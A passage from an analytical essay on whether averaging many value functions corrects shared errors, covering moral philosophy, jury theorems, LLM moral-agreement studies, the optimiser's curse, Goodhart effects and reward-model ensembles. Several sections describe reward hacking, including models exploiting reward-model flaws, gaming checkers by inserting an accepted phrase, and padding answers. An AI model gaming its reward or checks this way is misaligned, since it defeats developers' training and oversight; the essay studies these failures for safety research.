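Street gives reasons to think that the part everyone has in common is large. Across cultures and periods, people have judged that they have reason to survive, to help their families, to return favours and to shun or punish those who harm them. Other judgements are logically possible, such as that people owe more to strangers than to their own children, or that altruists deserve punishment. The natural explanation for why people don't generally make these judgements is that creatures inclined towards them left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards protecting their offspring and helping those who have helped them.

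In Street's account, natural selection shaped our values indirectly, through basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response. These tendencies then shaped our considered judgements. Culture and upbringing probably explain most of the differences between people's considered judgements today. But if we had evolved more like lions, with males inclined to kill offspring that weren't their own, the morality we reached by reflecting on our inclinations would presumably be very different. If this is right, averaging across cultures could cancel much of culture's influence on our values while leaving evolution's influence in place.

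The evolved part is an error only if it leads away from the truth, and Street argues that realists have no good account of how the two are related. If they say there is no relation, then evolution has pushed our values the way wind and tides push a boat bound for Bermuda, and only luck could have brought us to the right place. If a thousand boats sailed in the same wind, their average position would vary less than a single boat's, but the wind would have carried it just as far off course.

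Realists can instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and compares it with a simpler one, in which moral judgements helped our ancestors because they led to useful behaviour. For example, someone who feels bound to return favours will tend to receive more of them, whether or not people ought to return favours. Street thinks the simpler account is clearer, explains more and doesn't need to assume independent moral truths.

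Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, replies that tracking is less implausible than most people assume and that the three main objections to it fail. If he is right, a shared evolutionary influence could push everyone towards the truth. Street also admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative, and her argument targets realists. If moral truth instead depends on our attitudes, evolution helped to shape the standard as well as the judgements.

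Even without settling this dispute, we can say that universal agreement on an evolved judgement is weak evidence of its truth. We would expect people to favour their own children whether or not this is right, so finding one more person who does adds almost no evidence that it is.

### Near-consensus on grave wrongs

History provides more direct evidence of shared error. Williams argues that our society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society are responsible. Nearly every past society, he says, practised oppressive discrimination, launched unnecessary wars or approved of torture, and many of the people involved seem to have been sincere. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's parents grew up when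 Americans took racial segregation for granted. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if his own generation were the first to get everything right, and he expects the first that does to have had parents who got nearly everything right.

Judging the past by present values weakens this argument less than it seems to. If our present values are badly mistaken, we already share a grave error. If they are correct, almost every earlier society shared one, which suggests that confident societies are usually wrong about something important. As Williams accepts, the induction could still fail if the present generation is exceptional.

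The past consensus also depended partly on whose opinions counted. Enslaved people surely did not share their owners' opinion of slavery, and an average that included them equally would have given it a lower score. Some historical moral errors were thus shared only among the people whose judgement carried weight, and including more people can reduce such errors.

Including more people doesn't help beings that can't give a judgement, such as pigs and people who don't exist yet. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If pigs are a hundredth as conscious as humans, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people a year. Someone can speak for pigs or future people, but that person's estimate of their interests still reflects human biases.

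A society can err in either direction about who has moral standing. Williams considers the possibility that abortion is morally as serious as murder, and the opposite possibility that fetuses don't matter and society wrongly pressures women to accept the burden of unwanted pregnancies. On many issues, a society can go badly wrong by doing either too much or too little. An average between the extremes may then be a sensible hedge, but nothing guarantees that the truth is near the middle.

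Williams has a second argument, based on the number of issues. If we are 95 per cent confident that each of fifteen practices is not catastrophic, and the fifteen judgements are independent, our confidence that none is catastrophic should be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. The figure is lower if some mistakes exclude each other, as punishing too harshly and punishing too leniently do, and it falls to 25 per cent if all fifteen are mutually exclusive. But a common cause could make a society's mistakes cluster. In the extreme case, the society gets either all fifteen practices right or all fifteen wrong, and our confidence that it has avoided catastrophe can stay at 95 per cent, so independence makes things worse here. Williams calls the 46 per cent figure very conservative, but the possibility of clustering makes it less secure than he suggests. However, he also thinks that a full list would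 have far more than fifteen items, some with a chance of error well above 5 per cent.

### Whether reflection corrects shared errors

One reply to Street and Williams is that people have corrected some of their shared errors. Most societies no longer defend slavery, and this change didn't require new instincts.

Street answers that when people reflect on morality, they can only test some of their moral judgements against others, together with facts about the world. If natural selection has contaminated the whole stock of judgements, the ones people use as tests are contaminated too, and reflection will only make a set of mostly false judgements more consistent.

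This answer depends on how many of a person's judgements are bad. Suppose a slaveholder believes that unearned suffering is bad, that people should keep the fruits of their work, and that slavery is acceptable. If the first two beliefs are true, giving up the third to remove the inconsistency brings him closer to the truth. If they were false, he might resolve the inconsistency in the wrong direction. Reflection therefore works somewhat like a majority vote among a person's own judgements, and it too needs most of them to be sound. Street argues that most would not be sound if evolution bore no relation to moral truth. A realist who thinks that most of our basic judgements are sound can expect more from reflection, but he must explain how they came to be sound.

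Moral reform improves the average by changing individual value functions through argument, not by averaging them. Early reformers are outliers by definition, so an average taken before they have persuaded anyone gives their views little weight. A society that has debated slavery for a century will have a better average view of slavery than one that hasn't, but its average may be no better on questions it has not yet raised.

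Making an averaged value function permanent would also make permanent any errors its contributors shared at the time. Williams describes the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the matter. He argues that legislators should make policies easy to change, for example with clauses that end a policy unless people who have lived under it choose to renew it. The same precaution would suit an averaged value function.

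### Jury theorems and moral questions

Jury theorems show how majorities of independent, competent voters can be very reliable. In a separate survey also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann associate these theorems with the view that democratic decisions should track the truth rather than fairly represent people's views or preferences. The theorems therefore apply to moral questions only when the value functions can be judged against a common standard.

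Realists still have to show that votes on moral questions are independent in the required sense. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* divides the common causes of votes into evidential ones, which are related to the correct answer, and non-evidential ones, which are not. In a vote on abolition, former slaves' accounts of their treatment would be an evidential cause, while a custom of treating slavery as normal might be a non-evidential one.

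Holding all these causes fixed makes independence easier to defend but competence harder. A courtroom jury may face misleading testimony in one trial and accurate testimony in the next, but an evolved bias towards one's kin stays the same from vote to vote. If that bias makes people more often wrong than right on some moral question, the majority of a larger group will be more reliably wrong every time the question comes up. Dietrich and Spiekermann's weaker requirement, that high competence be at least as common as correspondingly low competence, would rule this out as a general pattern. But we can't tell whether people meet that requirement without knowing how often they are right about morality.

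In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund calls the obstacles to basing democracy on the jury theorem fatal. He still thinks democracy's authority depends partly on its tendency to make good decisions, but he sees no hope of making it a supreme device for discovering them. A defender of averaging could similarly claim only that an average of moral judgements may be reasonable to act on because it is fair and somewhat informative, even if adding more people will never make it reliable.

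### Agreement among language models

Researchers can't measure how strongly errors correlate without knowing the correct answers, and for human moral judgement nobody has a set of answers that all sides accept. The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, collected 40 million decisions. They showed strong overall preferences for sparing more lives, sparing humans over animals and sparing the young, but they couldn't show whether these preferences were correct. With language models, researchers can at least treat human judgements as the correct answers and check whether the models depart from them in the same direction.

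In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave a thousand Moral Machine dilemmas to five language models from American and Chinese developers, chosen partly to reduce correlated biases. The models voted privately and then, if they disagreed, debated for up to five rounds. The researchers estimated how much each of nine features of the dilemmas, such as the victims' ages, changed the chance that a model or a person would choose to spare someone. A gap of 0 between the model and human estimates would mean that the feature affected both equally.

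Pooling the private votes gave an average gap of 0.209. The gap averaged about 0.05 on six of the features. The other three accounted for 84 per cent of the total: whether the victims were obeying the law (0.758), whether they were passengers or pedestrians (0.475), and how old they were (0.341). The average of five models can hardly be that far from people's choices unless most of them err in the same direction. One of the five, a Qwen model, had an average gap of only 0.111 by itself, about half the pool's.

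The figure for the law is somewhat suspect. It rose to 0.995 after debate, and no feature can change the chance of being spared by more than 1, so either people are almost indifferent to whether victims obey the law, or the models favoured jaywalkers while people favoured the law-abiding. Both would be surprising, so the feature may have been miscoded. Without the figure for the law, the average gap before debate would be 0.14.

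Debate made the models agree more with each other and match people less. They were unanimous on 364 dilemmas before debating and 947 afterwards, but the average gap between their preferences and people's rose from 0.209 to 0.315. For choices between humans and animals, the gap rose from 0.03 to 0.37, as the models settled on simple rules such as always saving humans, while people's preferences were more moderate. The gaps for gender and age shrank, so debate did correct some biases. Because the experiment scored models against aggregated human choices, it couldn't detect errors that people and models share. If people undervalue animals, for example, a model that undervalued them equally would get a perfect score.

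Rising agreement is therefore a poor sign of rising accuracy. Suppose, for example, that five models each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions correctly. If their errors are independent and all five give the same answer, that answer is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Now suppose that on half the questions, all five repeat an answer they learned from the same source, which is also right 80 per cent of the time, and that they answer the rest independently. A unanimous answer is then right only 85 per cent of the time. With a hundred models, it would be right 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single model's answer, because a hundred models would almost never agree unless they were repeating the same source.

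In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had eight language models, now old, score how acceptable people's behaviour was in 42,501 dilemmas from an internet forum, according to each of five moral theories. Their system combines the scores into a consensus, estimates each model's reliability from how well its scores fit that consensus, and recalculates the consensus with more weight on the models it rates as more reliable, repeating these steps until the numbers settle. The calculation uses nothing from outside the group, so if most of the models share an error, the system will rate them as reliable and the dissenting model as unreliable. The formula also multiplies the models' probabilities as if their errors were independent, even though four of the eight belonged to the Llama family.

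The researchers say they want coherence rather than correctness, because they think such dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers. On that view, the consensus is closer to a compromise than an estimate. But they also retrain the models that depart furthest from the consensus, and suggest that if a retrained model then agrees with it, the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. A model could learn to reproduce a shared mistake just as well. Retraining also narrows the spread of the models' scores, which leaves less disagreement to reveal any mistake they share.

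## What happens when the averaged function is maximised

If a town builds whichever project has the highest average score, it will tend to choose a good project, but it will also tend to choose one that the average overrates. A longer list of projects makes it more likely that a badly overrated one will score highest.

### Accuracy on every option

One guarantee is easy to prove. Suppose the average is within ε of the standard for every option. Let *a* be the option with the highest average score and *b* the option that is really best. Then

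true value of *b* ≤ average score of *b* + ε ≤ average score of *a* + ε ≤ true value of *a* + 2ε

The outer steps hold because the average is within ε of the true value, and the middle step holds because no option has a higher average than *a*. Choosing *a* therefore loses at most 2ε of value compared with the best option. The loss can be that large. For example, if ε is 1, a clinic worth 8 and a library worth 6 could both average 7, and the town might choose the library.

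A small average error gives no such guarantee, as the ring road example showed. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, asked how strict a test would have to be to exclude the worst cases. Their test limits the share of possible outcomes on which a machine's value function may differ from people's. In one example, a machine controls two railway switches, which gives four possible outcomes:

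| | People's value | Machine's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The machine is right about three of the four outcomes but still chooses the crash. With twenty switches there are over a million outcomes, and an error on one of them is still enough to make the machine choose badly. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no outcome as perfect, only a test that demands complete agreement excludes every such function.

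They show that such functions exist but don't estimate how often training would produce one. They expect most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Averaging also gives some protection, because the crash is chosen only if most of the functions overrate it. If one function in ten scores the crash at 1 and the others score it at 0, its average is 0.1, and the trains go straight.

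### The optimiser's curse

Even when no function is biased, the top option's score is probably too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) explain why in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three projects are all worth 0, and the estimates of their value are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high on average, because a project comes top partly through its error. For 30 projects, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* estimates that the top one is overrated by about two standard deviations. The same calculation gives 2.5 for 100 projects and 4.9 for a million.

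When the town chooses by an average, the relevant standard deviation is that of the average's error. The table compares a single function with averages of 100 functions, assuming there are 100 options and each function's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The last column also assumes that the options' true values have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Standard deviation of the error | Overrating if all options are equally good | Regret if options vary |
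|---|---|---|---|
| One function | 1 | 2.5 | 0.73 |
| 100 functions, correlation 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| 100 functions, independent errors | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Overrating and regret are different problems. If all the options are equally good, the town will be disappointed by its choice, but no other choice would have been better. Regret arises when the options differ and an error makes a worse option score higher than a better one. Averaging a hundred independent functions almost eliminates regret, but with a correlation of 0.3, more than two-fifths of it remains. Increasing the number of correlated functions from a hundred to a million would reduce the overrating only from 1.39 to 1.37.

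The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. With gaps of one standard deviation, the chosen option is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations on average (the original paper gave 0.22), and the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time. With gaps of two, the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent.

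Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study the same problem for AI judges, which are models that score other models' answers. A system generates *K* answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the average's error has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, with a variance of at most *v*, they prove that

expected regret ≤ 2√(2*v* ln *K*)

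This is the 2ε bound with ε replaced by a limit on the likely size of the largest of *K* random errors. Because of the logarithm, the bound grows slowly with *K*, and raising *K* from 100 to a million multiplies it by only 1.7. Adding judges reduces *v*, but not below the part of the error that the judges share. That shared error changes which answer is chosen only if it differs between answers.

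Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each estimate with a prior view of how good such options usually are. This lowers high estimates, and lowers unreliable ones most. If all the estimates are equally reliable and have the same prior, the ranking stays the same and only the town's expectations fall. If some estimates are more reliable than others, the winner can change.

A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with a number of coins. One label reads 50 and is exact. Each of the other nine includes a random error, the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The highest of these reads 60, but all nine boxes hold 45 coins. The nine labels vary about as much as the dice alone would make them vary, so the boxes probably hold similar numbers of coins. The best guess for the box marked 60 is therefore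 close to the mean of the nine labels, about 49, and the box marked 50 is the better choice. This correction requires knowing how large the dice errors are. Someone with a hundred value functions would need to know the same about their shared error.

### Features that every function leaves out

The optimiser's curse comes from errors that vary at random from option to option, but a value function that omits something valuable has a more systematic error. Suppose the town divides 100 units of money between clinics and parks, and the true value of spending *x* on clinics and *y* on parks is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit spent on either does less good than the one before. The best plan spends 50 on each and has a value of about 14.1.

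Some of the value functions count only clinics and score a plan at √*x*, while the others count only parks and score it at √*y*. If a share *w* of the functions count only clinics, the average is *w*√*x* + (1 − *w*)√*y*. This average is highest when another unit of money would add the same amount to it whether spent on clinics or parks, which happens when *x* and *y* are in the ratio *w*² to (1 − *w*)². That plan's true value is 10/√(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²).

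| Share of functions that count only clinics | Clinics | Parks | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Nine in ten | 98.8 | 1.2 | 11.0 |
| Seven in ten | 84.5 | 15.5 | 13.1 |
| Half | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |

The last row is about the best case for averaging mistaken value functions. Maximising any one of its functions puts all the money into one thing and gives a plan worth 10, but maximising their average gives the best possible plan. The second row is less encouraging, because parks get little more than a hundredth of the money even though a tenth of the functions assign value to them. This happens because maximising magnifies the difference in weight.

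In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about objectives that omit something people value. In their model, people's utility rises with each of several attributes, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a machine maximises an objective that leaves out at least one. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could trade some of it for more of an attribute in its objective.

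That final state need not be terrible. In the town, the damage stops at 10, because spending on parks can't fall below zero and having no parks contributes zero value rather than a large negative one. If the true value were log *x* + log *y*, it would fall without limit as *y* approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers this more dangerous kind of case and needs two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad. This happens, for instance, when the attributes contribute separately to utility and each brings ever smaller gains relative to its cost. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Then, for any level of utility, the machine will eventually leave people below that level if that attribute's minimum is low enough.

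An average omits an attribute only if all its members do, so this theorem no longer applies if even one function includes parks. Cross and colleagues show that this may not help much. They consider objectives that increase with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Maximising one of these always leads to a state where no attribute can rise unless another falls. But people may value some of those states very little, and for each such state there is an objective that leads to it. In their example, a restaurant machine's objective includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, and the machine ends up serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction.

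Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting the machine change only the attributes its objective mentions, or revising the objective often. At each revision, people would list the attributes that currently matter most at the margin. If the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the revisions, each step improves the outcome until the most important attributes matter equally. A town could try something similar by spending a tenth of its money and then asking everyone for new scores. People who forgot about parks the first time might remember them after seeing them neglected.

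### Errors with heavy tails

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Very large errors are extremely rare when errors are normally distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. They model an option's score as its true value plus an error, keep only the options that score above a threshold, and study how the true value of those options changes as the threshold rises.

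The result of maximising the averaged function depends on whether the true value or the error is more likely to be extremely large. Suppose the two are independent and there is no upper limit on how good an option can be. If the error has very light tails, the true value of the selected options rises without limit as selection gets stronger. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the selected options end up no better on average than random ones, because an extremely high score nearly always results from an extremely large error.

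Averaging shrinks heavy-tailed errors, but their tails stay heavy. Suppose a function overrates an option by more than *t* with probability 1/*t*³, for large *t*. A large sum of heavy-tailed errors usually comes from one huge error, so for the average of 100 independent functions to overrate an option by *t*, one of them generally has to overrate it by 100*t*. The probability of this is about 100 × 1/(100*t*)³, or 1/(10,000*t*³). The town could therefore look at 10,000 times as many options before it expected to meet an error of a given large size, but a powerful enough search would still find one. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a single function would overrate an option by more than 3 about once in 740 cases. The average of 100 independent functions would have a standard deviation of 0.1, so an error of 3 would be 30 standard deviations.

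When developers train a language model to earn a high reward, they usually penalise it for drifting from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may not help when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. The model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little drift by giving a wildly overrated answer on rare occasions, without becoming more useful.

When Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two open reward models, the distributions were mostly close to normal, and one ambiguous set was also consistent with light tails. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it, and they warn that later reward models may differ. Their reassuring theorems also require errors to be independent of true value, and they think real errors probably aren't. Limiting the range of the scores would prevent the failure caused by heavy-tailed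 errors, but not the railway crash, because all the values in that example already lie between 0 and 1.

### Mistaking means for ends

Some shared errors come from the way researchers infer what people value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a small one that has the worst possible result. Its example has three states, which we can picture as home, an airport and a holiday. A day at home is worth 0, at the airport −1 and on holiday 1,000. Somebody who wants to travel has a one in a hundred chance of getting away each day they are at home, then spends a day at the airport and a day on holiday before returning. A round trip takes 102 days on average, so travelling whenever possible is worth (1,000 − 1)/102, or about 9.8 a day.

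Suppose a value function scores a day at the airport at 50, only a twentieth of the score of a holiday, because people who go there seem keen to do so. Under this function, travelling normally scores about 10.3 a day and staying at the airport for ever scores 50. A machine that maximises it will keep its owner at the airport for ever, which is really worth −1 a day, the lowest value any plan can have. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this three-state world, any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends leads to the worst outcome if the holiday is good enough and rare enough.

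The usual way of learning rewards from people's choices tends to mistake means for ends. People go to the airport because of where it leads, but the method treats each state as chosen for what it offers in itself. Marklund and colleagues show that with unlimited data on single steps, the learned function scores each state entirely by its prospects. Recruiting more people only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Averaging several learned functions on a common scale doesn't help much either, because the average has as much of this error as its members do on average, and never less than the member with the least.

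A shared false belief about how the world works can have a similar effect. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) imagine a supervisor who wants a machine to reach a safe state but mistakes which of two switches leads there, so she rewards pressing the wrong one. If a misleading diagram has caused everyone to make the same mistake, maximising the average of their rewards will also select the wrong switch. Scoring the final states instead of the switches would avoid this if the machine knows what the switches do.

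### Averages and cautious rules

A language model in training tends to exploit any flaw in its reward model, so engineers have tried combining the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble. They have compared taking the mean with more cautious rules. One rule guards against error by giving each option its lowest score from any member. Another subtracts a multiple of the variance of the members' scores from the mean, so an option scores lower the more the members disagree about it. The table shows how these rules work when three functions score four projects.

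| | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 6, 8, 10 | 8 | 6 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Stadium | 3, 3, 24 | 10 | 3 | −39 | 3 |
| Swimming pool | 4, 12, 14 | 10 | 4 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Ring road | 11, 11, 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | −50 |

Between the clinic and the stadium, the mean picks the stadium because of one absurd score, while both cautious rules pick the clinic. Between the clinic and the pool, the mean correctly picks the pool, and caution leaves the town 2 points worse off by rejecting a good project that people disagree about. If the ring road is on the list, every rule picks it.

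In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared the three rules in an experiment with small models. They used a large reward model as the standard and trained ensembles of five smaller ones on its judgements. The five learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. In some runs, they mislabelled a quarter of the examples to imitate disagreement among human annotators. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the ensemble chose one.

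Measured by the standard, all three rules did better than a typical single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with mislabelled ones. With mislabelled data, however, the answers chosen by the mean eventually got worse as the number of candidates grew. Neither cautious rule had this problem. When the researchers trained the language model on the ensemble's scores instead of using them to select answers, the cautious rules reduced the decline but prevented it only when a small penalty for drift was added. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

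These results support averaging, but they more strongly support the cautious rule of taking the lowest score. They also show that the mistakes of five models trained on the same data differed enough for this rule to be useful. Taking the lowest score protects against an overrated option as long as one model scores it correctly, whereas averaging protects against it only if the models' errors balance out.

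Later work has focused on errors that the members share. According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and co-authors found in 2023 that ensembles work better when their members already differ before the final stage of training, but that all members shared some failures, which could still be exploited. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetitive, long-winded or stylistically exaggerated answers as typical exploits, which score well although people judge them poorly. If the annotators slightly favoured long answers, all the reward models trained on their judgements may overrate padding in the same way.

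### What disagreement cannot reveal

Both cautious rules use disagreement as a sign of error. Suppose three judges give an answer 7, 8 and 9. They would give the same scores if the answer were worth 8 and their errors were −1, 0 and 1, or if it were worth 3 and their errors were 4, 5 and 6. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, we can add any amount to an answer's supposed quality and subtract it from every judge's supposed error without changing the scores. So no calculation from the scores alone, including a more sophisticated measure of disagreement, can reveal a shared error. Disagreement may not be a very good guide to the remaining errors either. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study of language reward models by Gleave and Irving, in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

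Detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality. Researchers often use one stronger AI judge, but Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in that judge's scores looks exactly like an error shared by all the others. If the stronger judge scores an answer 2 points too low, every member of the ensemble seems to overrate it by an extra 2 points. Using two outside measures with unrelated errors solves this. The researcher calculates the members' apparent errors against each measure, then how the two sets of errors vary together. This excludes the noise because the measures don't share it. For a mathematical answer, the two measures might be an exact checker and an AI judge from outside the ensemble. For the moral value of a ring road, it is hard to think of even one measure that everyone would accept.

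People don't always look for shared errors, even where good measures exist. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that audits of the automatic checkers used in AI training report how often the checkers wrongly accept an answer, but don't measure whether the errors on different questions are correlated. A model can learn little from the errors of a checker that errs at random in 5 per cent of cases. If the checker instead accepts every answer containing a certain phrase, it may err just as often at first, but the model can learn to include the phrase in its answers.

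### Keeping the disagreement

Instead of reducing several value functions to one score, a machine can keep all of them as possibilities. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of an assistant booking a flight for Alice. She has asked for the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually taken cheap ones. One value function therefore subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour, and the other subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. The flights (with unusually low fares) are:

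| Flight | Points lost if her request is right | Points lost if her past choices are right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 82 | 18 | 50 |
| $2, 5 hours | 47 | 23 | 35 |
| $6, 2 hours | 24 | 56 | 40 |
| $9, 1 hour | 18 | 82 | 50 |

The five-hour flight has the highest average score. If Alice's past choices reflect what she wants, it scores only 5 points below the best flight, but if she meant what she said, it scores 29 points below. An assistant that gave each function a probability of one half and maximised expected value would book the same flight, because the expected score is the average score. Keeping both possibilities open helps only if the assistant can ask Alice or put off irreversible steps until it knows more.

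Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the range of possibilities to be wide enough to include the truth when both sources are partly wrong. But an assistant that takes too many possibilities seriously will keep asking questions or do nothing, so they also want it to act confidently where the sources agree. They acknowledge that this is a problem if the sources agree on something undesirable, since the assistant won't ask Alice about a mistake that both functions make.

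A machine can also limit the damage from shared errors by maximising less. Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilisers, proposed by Taylor in 2016, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the best. A small average error then gives more protection than it does under full maximisation. If a machine picks evenly from the top tenth, no option has more than ten times its chance under a purely random choice, so the expected size of the chosen option's error is at most ten times the average error. In the earlier example of a hundred projects, where the only error was on a disastrous ring road, the town would build the road one time in ten instead of every time. The machine gives up some value when the averaged function is right. With 100 options whose true values have a standard deviation of 1, picking from the top tenth with a perfectly accurate function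 would yield about 1.7 on average, compared with 2.5 for the best option.

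## How the shape of value functions affects their average

The result of averaging value functions depends on their shape as well as their errors. A function's shape is how its scores fall as outcomes get further from its ideal point, the outcome it ranks first. Suppose three people share an office, and their ideal temperatures are 18, 19 and 26 degrees.

| How each person's score falls | Temperature with the highest average score |
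|---|---|
| With the square of the distance from the ideal | 21 |
| In proportion to the distance | 19 |
| Steeply, from a peak about a degree wide | about 18.5 |

If value falls with the square of the distance from a person's ideal, large distances count disproportionately, so the person who likes 26 has a lot of influence and the best temperature is the mean of the ideals. If value falls in proportion to distance, the best temperature is the median, because moving from 21 to 20 brings two people a degree closer to their ideals and takes only one a degree further away. If each value function has a narrow peak, the person who likes 26 gives both 18 and 19 a score near zero and so has no influence on the choice between them. The average is then highest where the ideals are most tightly clustered.

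### Broad hills and narrow peaks

With more people and more complicated outcomes, narrow peaks can prevent errors from cancelling at all. Suppose outcomes can vary in *d* independent dimensions. For a clinic, these might include size, location and opening hours. The best outcome is a point in this space, the true centre. Each value function's ideal point misses the centre in every dimension by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The functions have no shared error, which is about the most favourable case for averaging.

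If the functions fall with squared distance, averaging works very well. By the same algebra that gave the identity about disagreement and error, the average of *n* such functions is

average score of *x* = −(squared distance from *x* to the mean ideal) − (spread of the ideals)

The spread does not depend on *x*, so the average is highest at the mean ideal. The expected squared distance between the mean ideal and the true centre is *dσ*²/*n*, compared with *dσ*² for a single function's ideal.

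Now suppose each function is a narrow peak and gives an outcome at distance *r* from its ideal a score of exp(−*r*²/2*w*²), where *w* is the peak's width. The score is 1 at the ideal, 0.61 at a distance of *w*, 0.14 at 2*w* and 0.01 at 3*w*. To find how the average scores the true centre, we can start with one dimension. If a function's ideal misses the centre by *e*, it gives the centre a score of exp(−*e*²/2*w*²). Weighting this by the probability of each error gives the expected score:

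∫ [exp(−*e*²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π))] × exp(−*e*²/2*w*²) d*e* = 1/√(1 + σ²/*w*²)

The errors in different dimensions are independent, so we multiply *d* of these factors together:

expected score of the true centre = (1 + σ²/*w*²)^(−*d*/2)

Compare this with the average score of one person's ideal. That person's own function scores it at 1, which contributes 1/*n* to the average. The other functions add a little. The difference between two people's errors has twice the variance of a single error, so each of the others gives the ideal an expected score of only (1 + 2σ²/*w*²)^(−*d*/2), which is much smaller than the centre's score when there are many dimensions. If we ignore it, the centre outscores a typical person's ideal when (1 + σ²/*w*²)^(−*d*/2) is greater than 1/*n*, or in other words when

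*n* > (1 + σ²/*w*²)^(*d*/2)

The table shows roughly how many functions this requires.

| | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 40 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors half as large as the width | 3 | 9 | 87 |
| Errors equal to the width | 32 | 1,024 | 1 million |
| Errors twice the width | 3,125 | 10 million | 95 trillion |

Including the other functions' contributions raises the figure of 32 to 37 and hardly changes the million.

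With too few functions, the average is a set of separate spikes, one for each person, and maximising it means choosing one of them. Suppose the standard is also a peak of width *w*, there are forty dimensions, and errors equal the width. The outcome that maximises the average of thirty functions will then almost certainly be worth less than a thousandth of the best one. The mean of the thirty ideal points has an expected value of (1 + 1/30)^(−20), or 52 per cent of the best, and with 190 functions this rises to 90 per cent. The functions therefore contain plenty of information about where the centre is, but averaging their scores wastes it because each function is nearly zero far from its own ideal.

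Averaging the ideals is better only if the functions are estimates of one centre. If the thirty people want different things, the mean ideal may be a terrible compromise, since each of them scores it at nearly zero, while building one person's ideal at least satisfies that person. So the same scores can favour the mean ideal when we are pooling evidence and one person's ideal when we are settling a compromise.

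Shared errors also reduce value more when the standard is a narrow peak. If every function is off by half the peak's width in the same direction in each of forty dimensions, averaging even infinitely many of them leads to an outcome worth e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent, of the best.

### Whether value is fragile

Human values may have such narrow peaks. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claimed that a future not shaped by a goal system that inherits human morality in detail will contain almost nothing of worth. He imagined minds that have nearly all our values but lack one. A mind without our dislike of repetition might replay a single excellent experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but didn't care whether the discovery was real, might settle for the feeling. One that valued discoveries but not conscious experience might fill the universe with discoveries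 that nobody enjoys. Yudkowsky accepted that losing some values would be less destructive, and left most of the supporting argument to his earlier essays.

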